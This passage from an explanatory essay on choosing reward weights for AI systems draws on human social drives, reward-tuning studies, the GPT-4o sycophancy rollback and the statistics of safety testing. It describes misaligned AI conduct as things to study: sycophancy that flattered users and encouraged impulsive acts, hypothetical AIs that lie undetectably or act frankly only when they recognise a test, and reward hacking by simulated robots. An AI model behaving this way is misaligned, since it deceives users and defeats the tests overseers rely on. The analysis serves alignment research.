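|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes would prefer to give an AI only the top row. Sympathy Reward would make it care how people feel, including people far away. Approval Reward makes people want to help, get credit and follow norms. They can also get a little Approval Reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, which is how Byrnes explains pride.

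Each reward is dangerous without the other. Sympathy Reward alone would give people a reason to override the wishes of anyone who is unhappy, for instance by slipping antidepressants into their drinks. Byrnes thinks people mostly don't want to do such things because Approval Reward discourages it. But an AI that cared only about approval would flatter people, or brainwash them if it planned further ahead.

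A strong weight on sympathy can also fail to produce help, because looking away relieves the discomfort just as helping does. Suppose a friend's suffering gives you w points of displeasure, where w is your weight on sympathy. Helping ends the displeasure but takes 3 points of effort, while looking away ends it and takes 1 point. You put up with the displeasure if w is below 1 and look away if w is above 1, so no increase in the weight makes you help.

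Now suppose helping also earns 2.5 points of approval, including your own pride. The net loss from helping falls to 0.5, so you help whenever w is above 0.5. Byrnes gives Approval Reward as part of the reason people don't always look away.

### Are personality differences differences in drives?

Twin and adoption studies make it likely that people differ partly for inborn reasons. As Byrnes explains in *Heritability*, growing up in the same home does little to make people's adult personalities alike, while identical twins are alike even when they grow up in different families.

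But people don't necessarily inherit the strength of a drive. In the interview *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer accepts that all behaviour is heritable but sees nothing resembling a genetic explanation of why people behave differently. He argues that people with similar genes tend to follow similar paths, so divorce can run in families without anything like a divorce gene.

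As with appetite, a drive may have more than one setting. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series on a psychology blog, treats drives as governors, which correct departures from a target as a thermostat does. Governors differ in how far they let things drift from the target and in gain, which is how hard they correct an error of a given size. High gain brings faster changes but can overshoot, and from outside it might look like a tendency to overreact. Byrnes shares the blog's interest in drives but thinks it handled the details badly. Even so, if drives have several settings, a personality score can't show which one differs.

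Some traits may have no drive of their own. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a by-product of how brains learn to predict reward, and that evolution didn't have to add it for its social benefits. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta, so people without a dedicated drive for empathy would soon learn that they aren't hurt when a friend is. If Millidge is right, designers have no inborn weight on empathy to copy.

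In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the leading theory of norms, that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for handling rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution. This only partly challenges Byrnes, because Approval Reward contains no rules. It makes approval pleasant, and culture determines what people approve of.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports that part of his account, arguing that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. But that argument doesn't show how much of the desire for approval is inborn, or how much its strength varies from person to person.

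### From drives to conduct

Even if personality differences do come from drives, behavior may be a poor guide to the settings of those drives. In *Heritability*, Byrnes himself proposes that genes shape traits, which then combine in complicated ways to produce outcomes. One person gets divorced after a string of affairs, and another because depression has worn down the marriage. People may seek company because they want to be loved or because they want to be feared. Serious sports injuries may depend on thrill-seeking multiplied by weak bones, so that neither does much harm without the other.

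Comparisons between relatives are consistent with this. If the effects of genes simply added up, siblings would be about half as similar as identical twins, because they share about half of the genes that vary between people. In a study of neuroticism, the tendency to feel worried and upset, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.42 to 0.49. Ordinary siblings' scores should then have correlated at 0.21 to 0.25, but they correlated at 0.07 to 0.14. Combinations of genes would explain the gap, because siblings share only about a quarter of gene pairs. Identical twins may also have more similar experiences, which would explain part of the gap.

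Identical twins share all their genetic settings, so their similarity is some evidence of what would happen if a designer copied the whole set. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the designer raised only the weight on sympathy.

Turkheimer goes further and argues that human development is too complex for the effects of individual genes and experiences to be traced. Byrnes thinks Turkheimer gives up too soon, because his argument doesn't explain why twins raised in different cities are so alike. Their similarity does show that a full set of genes has a fairly repeatable effect, but Turkheimer could still be right that nobody can trace that effect to individual genes.

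Most of these studies compare families within one rich country, so they can miss the effects of anything nearly every child there experiences, such as a shared culture, and of rare experiences such as extreme neglect and malnutrition, which can do lasting damage. No twin study includes anything like the upbringing of an AI. Even within a country, upbringing can affect where a disposition leads. Byrnes cites a 2012 study by Hatemi and McDermott in which family background strongly influenced which political party people identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall.

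### An AI outside the human range

In his introductory series (revised January 2026), Byrnes describes an easy and a hard argument that an AI with social instincts would be safe. The easy argument is that the AI is within the human range in every respect, so everything we know about people applies to it. The hard argument requires a theory of exactly how inborn drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions. Designers would then use that theory to predict how a particular AI would turn out.

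Only the easy argument would let designers apply human variation directly, and Byrnes expects it to fail. The AI is unlikely to grow up in a human body or community. Programmers will probably understand only part of the circuitry behind human social instincts. They could also give the AI ten times as many virtual neurons as fit in a human brain, and Byrnes doesn't know whether extra intelligence would change its motives. That leaves the hard argument, which he says would need a textbook that nobody has written.

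The biggest worry in *My AGI safety research* is that human social instincts have good effects only in something that runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. Those conditions might have to last as long as the AI is running, and the paper expresses doubt that this is feasible.

Human drives offer no guidance on how an AI's sympathy term should scale with the number of people it talks to. A person responds to a few people at a time, but an AI might talk to a million, which nobody has ever done. If the term added up everyone's feelings, it could overwhelm every other term, but if it averaged them, one person's agony would hardly register.

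Designers also have to decide whom the AI should sympathise with. Human brains seem to rely on inborn cues such as faces, voices and touch, yet people still disagree about whether to care about flies. Byrnes leans towards tuning the AI to care about people specifically, and having it treat animals well to the extent that people want that. A larger weight on sympathy wouldn't help anyone the AI failed to recognise as a person.

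### Removing spite and raising compassion

Since an AI will be outside the human range anyway, designers might try to improve on human nature. Byrnes suggests that they could reduce spite, perhaps to zero, and raise compassion, perhaps beyond any human level. He suspects that different groups of cells handle friends and enemies, which would let designers adjust compassion and spite separately. The simplest change would be to make the AI treat everyone as a friend, so that nothing ever triggered Schadenfreude Reward or Provocation Reward. Such an AI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

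The circuit reads other people by briefly simulating what they feel, so leaving out a major emotion could disrupt that process. Byrnes thinks designers might have to include a little spite, include it only during training, or find some other workaround. He also warns that some good and bad instincts may be inseparable.

Sympathy and Approval are more closely tied together than compassion and spite. Byrnes thinks the same circuitry produces both Sympathy and Approval, depending on the situation. If so, people with strong circuitry will tend to have plenty of each, and people with weak circuitry little of either. That would make human variation less useful to designers, who most need to learn about the balance between the two. They could give an AI separate weights for Sympathy and Approval, but they might find few people with a similar balance to learn from.

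Raising compassion also has drawbacks. *Social drives 1* describes how strong sympathy can lead someone to help one person at another's expense, or to make a person feel better now but leave them worse off later. Strong sympathy also lets others manipulate the sympathetic person by showing or faking distress.

A more sympathetic AI would also have more reason to avoid noticing suffering. Byrnes lists five ways in which people's sympathy fails to respond:

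- They don't pay attention to the sufferer.
- They don't see the sufferer as a person.
- They treat the sufferer as an enemy.
- They treat the sufferer as unimportant.
- They believe that the sufferer is fine.

Making the AI treat everyone as a friend would block only one of these.

The kidney donors suggest that strong sympathy can be harmless in people, but they can't show what happens beyond the human range. Suppose the benefit of compassion is x − 0.02x³, where x is the number of standard deviations above the human average. The benefit is 0.98 at x = 1 and 1.84 at x = 2, so a survey of ordinary people would show a nearly straight line. But the benefit peaks near x = 4, falls to 0.14 at x = 7 and is −2.24 at x = 8. Real compassion may not follow this curve, but Byrnes gives the same general warning about pushing human traits to extremes in *Heritability*.

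### Would honesty survive great power?

Almost everyone in a personality study lives among people of similar power, who can discover and punish a lie, but a very powerful AI might not have such peers. Byrnes went back and forth on how much this matters, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the question as another exchange between his pessimist and his optimist.

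The pessimist first argues that an AI with the human desire for prestige might brainwash people into adoring it. The second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines the shame of being caught, but only because he plausibly could be. A far more capable AI could invent lies that nobody would ever discover, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can produce cooperation among people who can shame one another, but can't make a superintelligent AI be nice to humans.

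The optimist thinks pride in being honest and correct explains Byrnes's behavior better than fear of disapproval does. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it. But he hardly minds disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it, as long as he is confident he is right. The optimist adds that fear of discovery wouldn't make a ruthless AI safe, because it would wait until it had a really good plan.

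The pessimist replies that pride may last for a while but eventually needs real experiences of approval and of getting caught. People start to behave badly or irrationally in isolation, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also hopes that programmers could find whatever makes human niceness depend on social contact and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this because of a deeper problem with how an AI should keep updating its sense of good and bad.

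Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme power, but only if they develop in the right way. The one he favours most starts as a strong dislike of feeling confused. A person who has it enjoys clear explanations, comes to admire people who provide them, and eventually takes pride in being honest and clear. He thinks this is more promising than training an AI to seek a particular person's approval, because an AI can win approval by seeming honest, which is probably easier to learn than honesty.

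Byrnes's introspection and the example of Lee are weak evidence for either side. Byrnes is one person with ordinary power. Lee's power was never absolute, as the optimist admits, and those who criticize his government for detaining opponents without trial would dispute the example.

Watching more people in ordinary life wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Suppose a lie gains someone 1 point. Let p be the chance that others discover it, S the shame if they do, and q the loss of pride whether they do or not. The person stays honest if

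pS + q > 1

Anna cares only about shame (S = 50, q = 0), and Ben cares only about pride (S = 0, q = 1.5). When the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, Anna expects to lose 2.5 points by lying and Ben 1.5, so both tell the truth, and Anna has the stronger reason to. When the chance drops to 0.1 per cent, Anna expects to lose only 0.05 points, so she lies. Ben still expects to lose 1.5, so he tells the truth. A designer who had seen them only at 5 per cent might well have chosen to copy Anna's weights.

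### What human data could still supply

Researchers could tell Anna and Ben apart by making discovery less likely and seeing who starts to lie. But short experiments would probably overstate how robust honesty is. Byrnes expects people to feel some reluctance to lie even when they know nobody will find out, because the situation reminds them of times when somebody did. Studying people who have held great power for years would avoid this problem, but there are few of them, and people who seek power may already differ from everyone else.

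Personality research may be most useful for suggesting which reward terms need a counterweight. Byrnes's theory implies several candidates that researchers could look for in people:

- Strong sympathy with little concern for approval may lead people to override others' wishes.
- Strong sympathy with little pride in being compassionate may lead them to look away.
- A strong desire for approval with little dislike of confusion may produce flatterers.

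These claims are each about a combination of traits, so researchers would have to test whether the effect of one trait depends on the level of another. In the earlier example, sympathy led to helping only when helping also earned enough approval. A survey that averaged over everyone could find only a weak link between sympathy and helping. Researchers would also need enough people with unusual combinations, who may be hard to find if sympathy and approval are correlated.

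If a combination often goes wrong in people, designers have a specific failure to look for when they test an AI. Designers learn less from a combination that usually goes well, because the AI might be able to do things that the people in the study couldn't.

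## Setting weights by trial and error

Studies of people may suggest which failures to look for, but they don't supply any numbers. Developers usually find those by trying some weights and changing them when they dislike the result:

1. Choose the weights, often by guesswork or from an earlier project.
2. Train a policy with them.
3. Watch what the policy does, and score it on tests that are separate from the reward.
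4. Change the weights to correct whatever looks wrong.
5. Repeat until the behaviour is good enough or the money runs out.

Suppose the designers of the diet assistant start with weights of 1:2:1 on solving the problem, pleasing the user and avoiding harm. Testers notice the flattery, so the designers halve the weight on pleasing, and the next version gives frank answers. The designers didn't need to calculate that the boundary between flattery and frankness was at a weight of 1.17 on pleasing.

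The best argument for trial and error is that it needs no theory of how weights affect behaviour, since the available theory is weak. Nobody could have predicted from the weighted sum that tripling the weight on diagram rules would make Llama break more of them, but a single training run showed it. When training takes little compute and the acceptable range is wide, as it was for most of the weights in the simulated arm, a few guesses may be enough. Designers can also learn what they want by watching a trained system. For example, people building a self-driving car may not think to reward passenger comfort until they see how hard the car brakes.

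Trial and error works well when failures during testing are harmless and the tests resemble real use. If a simulated robot arm presses the wrong button, its designers lose some computing time and can try again.

### What tuning did to driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. Eight of the research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all had started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

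Knox and colleagues also worked out how much risk the finished rewards would accept. Let S be the total reward for a successful trip, C the total loss from a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and 0 the reward for leaving the car parked. If the chance of success is p, driving beats parking when

pS > (1 − p)C

The two are equal when p/(1 − p) = C/S, which means C/S successful trips for every crash. With trips of length L, the distance per crash at that point is

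L × (C/S + 0.5)

where the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. If a trip is 10 km long, success earns 10 points and a crash costs 20, the reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 25 km.

The researchers had enough information to do this calculation for nine of the ten papers. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total to a trip that ended in a crash than to staying parked. The other two gave such a trip a lower total. But the researchers roughly estimated that even the stricter of the two would give a higher total to driving than to staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

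A car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and a heavy crash penalty may teach it never to move. Trial and error therefore favours crash weights that get the car moving at this stage, but these are far too low for a car that can already drive. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the proper crash weight first, then starting training with a lower weight and raising it as the car improves.

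In the example above, designers who accept one crash per million kilometres would have to make the penalty for a crash about 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip. They are unlikely to find that number by watching the car, because they would have to test it for millions of kilometres to notice that a smaller penalty was wrong.

Knox and colleagues still see some use for trial and error. They think it probably catches blatant loopholes, such as a car that drives in circles to collect points for progress. They also accept changing the reward when watching the system has changed the designers' understanding of what counts as success. But they object to changing the definition of success because a particular algorithm has trouble learning it.

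### Weights that suit one learning algorithm

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their latest reward function. The researchers then tested the method in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its real score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

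A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number is the weight on a term that is 1 in that situation and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 sets of numbers and ranked the sets by the agents' real scores. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the sets again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

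One setting they changed was the discount factor γ. The algorithm multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so distant rewards count for less. Suppose designers add a nearby bonus of 0.1 to guide the agent towards a goal worth 1 that is nine steps away.

| Discount factor | Present value of the goal | Larger than the 0.1 bonus? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | Yes, by far |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | Barely |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | No |

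A bonus that is safe at a discount factor of 0.99 would distract the agent from the goal at 0.5. A reward function is overfitted when it performs better than an alternative with the designers' algorithm and settings, but worse across the wider range of algorithms and settings that people might use.

Some of the disagreement between the rankings must be noise, because each agent's score depends partly on luck and the researchers trained only ten agents per reward function. But they repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times, and large differences remained. With one reward function, agents spent between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger in total during training when γ was 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when it was 0.8.

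Next, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, each had an hour to design a reward for the game and choose an algorithm. Each received $40, and the ten with the best agents got $10 more. On average they tried about four reward functions. Twenty-five of them submitted a reward function that described the task correctly when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 submitted one that still did when the corners were opposite. The game picked a new layout for each agent, so someone who trained only a few agents could easily have missed the layouts with opposite corners.

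The most common mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the points would add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the order of the values looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at every step, while one that goes to eat loses a point for almost every step of the thirsty walk back.

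Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards. A participant counted as overfitting if they had rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is harsh, because participants had only been asked to do well with the algorithm they chose themselves, but overfitting matters to anyone who reuses a reward later. One participant rejected a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN, a standard algorithm, and submitted one that scored 1,031 with it.

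This was one small game, but something similar happens with language models. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* tested rewards of −1 and 0 for an invalid diagram. The table shows the valid outputs' average score for following the diagram rules.

| Model | Invalid diagram scores −1 | Invalid diagram scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned on examples first | 0.926 | 0.917 |
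| Llama, original | 0.664 | 0.850 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on examples first | 0.888 | 0.750 |
| Qwen, original | 0.875 | 0.784 |

Removing the penalty hurt both versions of Qwen, made almost no difference to the fine-tuned Llama and apparently helped the original Llama, although that model then produced fewer valid diagrams. A developer who tuned the penalty on one model and reused it on another could easily make the second model worse.

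### How researchers choose weights now

Recent papers on language models describe much the same practice. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains small models to use tools, chose its three reward weights using checks on development data, because a full search would have taken too much compute, with a complete training run for every combination. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which covers a system that answers questions across languages, describes starting with three equal weights and lowering the one for using the right language to 0.5 so that it wouldn't dominate early training.

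Some researchers then compare their choice with a few alternatives. *CAREAgent* (2026), on a system that suggests clinical orders, weights format, reasoning and the final answer 1:3:6, and compares this with 1:1:1 and 1:6:3. The original weights scored highest on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), on writing medical case reports, compares a set of six weights chosen by rule of thumb with equal weights and two other sets. The rule-of-thumb weights had the best average.

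The wins are evidence of good judgement if the researchers settled on their defaults before making these comparisons, but they show very little if the researchers chose those defaults because they had won. Either way, three or four settings are a tiny part of the possible range. *LatentWeave* (2026), which uses weighted rewards to improve a model's answers without retraining it, includes a similar comparison of four settings and warns that the result favours its default only among the settings tried.

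Other researchers have handed the whole loop to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots. In one run, the language model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button, and the resulting robots' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. The system kept the best function, gave the language model data on how each reward term had changed during training, and asked for a revision. Later rounds helped less and less. The researchers think this is because most functions were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

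Automation makes it easier to try more weights, but someone still has to recognise bad behaviour. When two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots, they found that high-scoring robots often moved strangely. On the humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

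The study had only two viewers, but the problem with the itch-scratching robot doesn't depend on their taste. Force is hard to see in a video, and designers can't correct a weight in response to harm they don't notice. The viewers' ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on simple tasks such as pressing buttons, but only 0.36 on the care tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

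OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows how trial and error can fail even at a company with many tests. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. For each update, developers typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The combined model's results were generally good in offline evaluations, in which the company runs a model on prepared questions. They were also generally good in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's.

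Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily, but the testers didn't name it as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. The company's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from users, and it decided to launch the model.

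The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

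OpenAI is sure about the events, the test results and its own decision, which it called a mistake, but it is less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial separately but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably increased it because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also said that memory could increase sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not give the weights or describe an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

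The proposed cause is plausible, because changes that are safe separately can easily be harmful together. With equal weights, the diet assistant gives the frank answer. It still does if only the weight on pleasing rises, to 1.1 (2.14 points to the flattering answer's 2.10), or if only the weight on avoiding harm falls, to 0.8 (1.92 to 1.90). Developers who tested each change separately would have approved both, but with both changes the flattering answer wins by 2.00 to 1.96.

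Other accounts put more of the blame on user ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That post describes thumbs-up ratings as a normal part of training, while the later one describes a reward based on them as new in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI made many versions of the update and used intelligence and safety tests to narrow them down to a handful. In A/B tests, users preferred the version known inside the company as HH and came back to it most. The team responsible for the model's tone objected that HH was too eager to flatter and to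 keep conversations going. According to the reporters, OpenAI's teams later concluded that they had put too much weight on the conversations users liked.

A larger A/B test wouldn't have caught this, because the users did prefer HH and adding more of them would only have made that result more certain. Some people stayed attached to GPT-4o well beyond the April update. When OpenAI was about to retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that its fans were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold.

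Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI returned to was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases weren't limited to the few days when HH was in use, and we can't tell from the reporting how many a different model would have prevented.

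OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to rely more on hands-on testing, let some users try models early and explain even subtle updates. Most of this would help the company notice bad behaviour sooner. OpenAI also said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily in the reward, which gives its developers another weight to choose.

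### Searching many settings

Five weights with ten possible values each make 100,000 combinations. Since only the ratios matter, designers can fix one weight at 1, but that still leaves 10,000 combinations. Training the simulated arm took at least 12 hours per run, and at that rate 10,000 runs one after another would take almost 14 years.

Designers don't need to try them all, however. If a share s of the combinations is acceptable, the chance that n random tries include at least one of those is

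1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the possible weight combinations are acceptable, 59 random tries give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only 0.1 per cent are acceptable, the same chance takes about 3,000 tries. A narrow acceptable range is therefore a bigger problem than a large number of combinations.

The harder part is recognising a good setting. Every test score includes some luck, and the setting with the highest score has probably had good luck. If 100 settings are equally good and their test errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the setting's true performance, where a standard error is the typical size of the error in a test score. Suppose each setting gets 80 per cent of answers right and the test has 400 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, so the winner will appear to get about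 85 per cent right, but designers who test it again should expect 80 per cent.

The effect is smaller with fewer settings, at about 1.5 standard errors for ten and 1 for four. It is also smaller when every setting answers the same questions, because a hard set of questions lowers all the scores together. Choosing the highest score is still useful when the settings differ in true quality. If true quality varies as much as the test errors do, about half of the top setting's lead over the average is real.

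### What a clean test can prove

For rare failures, designers need to know how much they can conclude from seeing none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, designers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. In April 2025, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 500,000 failures a week. To lower the bound to one in a million, designers would need 3 million conversations without a failure.

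The trials also have to be independent and similar to real use. A thousand rewordings of ten questions count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials, and the bound can fail when real inputs differ from the tested ones. For a failure that no test covers, n is effectively zero, however many other tests the model passes.

Tuning weakens the bound further. Suppose designers try 100 settings, each of which fails in 1 per cent of conversations, and test each one on 300 conversations. A single setting has only a 4.9 per cent chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 1 − 0.951¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. For a setting that passes, the 3/n bound would give a failure rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That is just true in this example. If every setting failed in 1.5 per cent of conversations, the bound would be false for any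 setting that passed, and there would still be about a 66 per cent chance that at least one did.

### Fresh tests and sweeps

Fresh test data can correct for a lucky choice. Designers set aside some test questions, choose the weights without looking at those questions, and use the questions once to test the winning choice. The new score is a fair estimate, and 3/n applies again. If the designers dislike the result and change the weights, those questions have become part of the tuning, and the next test needs new ones.

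To find out whether the weights suit only one algorithm or one lucky training run, designers have to train again with new random starting points and with any algorithm or model they may switch to later. Testing the trained model on fresh questions isn't enough. More questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped OpenAI either, because it needed a different kind of test.

A sensitivity sweep measures how far the weights can move before the behaviour gets worse. In *ProSR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about space in images, the researchers halved and doubled each of two weights, both 0.1 by default, while keeping the other fixed. Average accuracy stayed between 68.5 and 69.3 per cent, so the default seems to be within a fairly wide acceptable range. A setting that scores far better than all its neighbours is more likely to have scored well by luck.

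However, an average can hide an important change. Halving one of the two weights in *ProSR* lowered accuracy by only half a point, but one diagnostic measure of faulty reasoning rose about elevenfold, from 0.0017 to 0.0186. Designers who sweep a weight should look at each result separately, especially measures of harm.

Sweeping one weight at a time also misses the effects of changing weights together. For five weights, halving and doubling each takes ten extra training runs, while testing every combination of half, default and double takes 3⁵ = 243 runs, including the default. The smaller sweep would miss a case like the diet assistant's, where a little more weight on pleasing and a little less on avoiding harm are each safe alone but together lead to flattery. Designers can test the few pairs they most suspect, such as a term that rewards approval and the term meant to restrain it.

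As with the simulated arm, designers who sweep a weight can find the edge of its acceptable range only by going past it. If the first sign of a bad weight could be a catastrophic error, they have to stop before the edge without knowing where it is.

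## Why weights that pass tests can fail in deployment

Suppose an assistant has two reward terms, one for pleasing the user and one for solving the problem, and the two scores coincide in every test. Users are happy when the assistant solves their problem and unhappy when it doesn't. The designers compare weights of 0.9 on pleasing and 0.1 on solving with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If both terms give a test answer the score r, the totals are

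0.9r + 0.1r = r

0.1r + 0.9r = r

The two sets of weights therefore tie on every test. After release, a user makes a request for which the reward terms rank the possible answers differently. Answer X fully pleases the user but solves nothing, while answer Y solves most of the problem but doesn't please the user.

| Answer | Pleases user | Solves problem | Total at 0.9:0.1 | Total at 0.1:0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
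| X | 1 | 0 | **0.90** | 0.10 |
| Y | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | **0.72** |

The first weights rank X higher, and the second rank Y higher. More tests of the old kind would not have revealed this difference because they would only have produced more ties. Any weight on pleasing from 0 to 1 (with the rest on solving) passes those tests, but on this request, any weight on pleasing above 0.44 makes X win.

In practice, training can make a model better at pleasing people without making it better at solving their problems, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a language model learned from a reward model of human preferences. Human evaluators' scores for its performance rose by 9.4, while its score on the true objective fell by 1.8.

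The example assumes that something applies the weights when the assistant answers. Chatbots usually don't calculate a reward while talking to a user, and act on whatever they learned in training. If the two terms also coincided throughout training, the assistant would have learned the same thing from either set of weights, so something other than the weights determines whether it picks X or Y. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how the model should behave, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

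When two reward terms usually favour the same option, designers can build cases where they favour different ones. If the weights sum to 1, and option X scores 1 for pleasing and 0 on the other term while option Y scores 0 for pleasing and s on the other term, X wins when the weight on pleasing is above s/(1 + s). That boundary is 0.17 when s is 0.2, 0.33 when s is 0.5 and 0.44 when s is 0.8, so a few such cases can show roughly where an acceptable weight has to be. Waiting for these cases to turn up is much slower. If one request in 1,000 separates the terms, 300 random requests have only a 26 per cent chance of including one.

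Designers can work out which cases to build by recording each term's score separately and looking for pairs of terms whose scores nearly always move together. Five terms make only ten pairs to check. The cases that separate the terms in a pair have to go into training as well as the tests, because otherwise training gives the model no reason to prefer Y.

Terms that agreed in tests can come apart later for several reasons. The diet assistant could run into all of these:

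| Source of shift | What might happen to the diet assistant |
|---|---|
| Training changes the policy | It begins to write kinds of answer that the harm scorer has never seen |
| Situations are new | A user with an eating disorder asks for a plan, and no test covered that |
| Capability or power grows | A stronger version can talk users into liking a bad diet |
| Learning continues | Developers train the next version on this one's conversations |
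| The model recognises tests | It is frank when a request looks like a test and flattering otherwise |

### Training changes the answers that a term has to score

A reward term can look accurate because the starting model seldom writes the answers that the term scores wrongly. Suppose a learned scorer correctly scores 999 of every 1,000 answers from the starting model, but gives the top score of 1 to the remaining answer, which is worthless and should score 0. The scorer's average error is 0.001. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the model gradually learns to write more of these worthless answers. Once it writes nothing else, the average error is 1, although the scorer hasn't changed.

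*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons held back from its training can't guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. More data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that even with unlimited data from the starting policy, a reward model learns only the best approximation of people's preferences for that policy's answers. If the model can't represent those preferences exactly, this approximation may be poor for the answers the policy gives later in training.

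In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a starting policy. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across that policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy's. They tested this definition in the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, in a language model, and in a small game about watering tomatoes. The robot in the game earned extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appeared watered from there.

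The proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy in all five. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Starting policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
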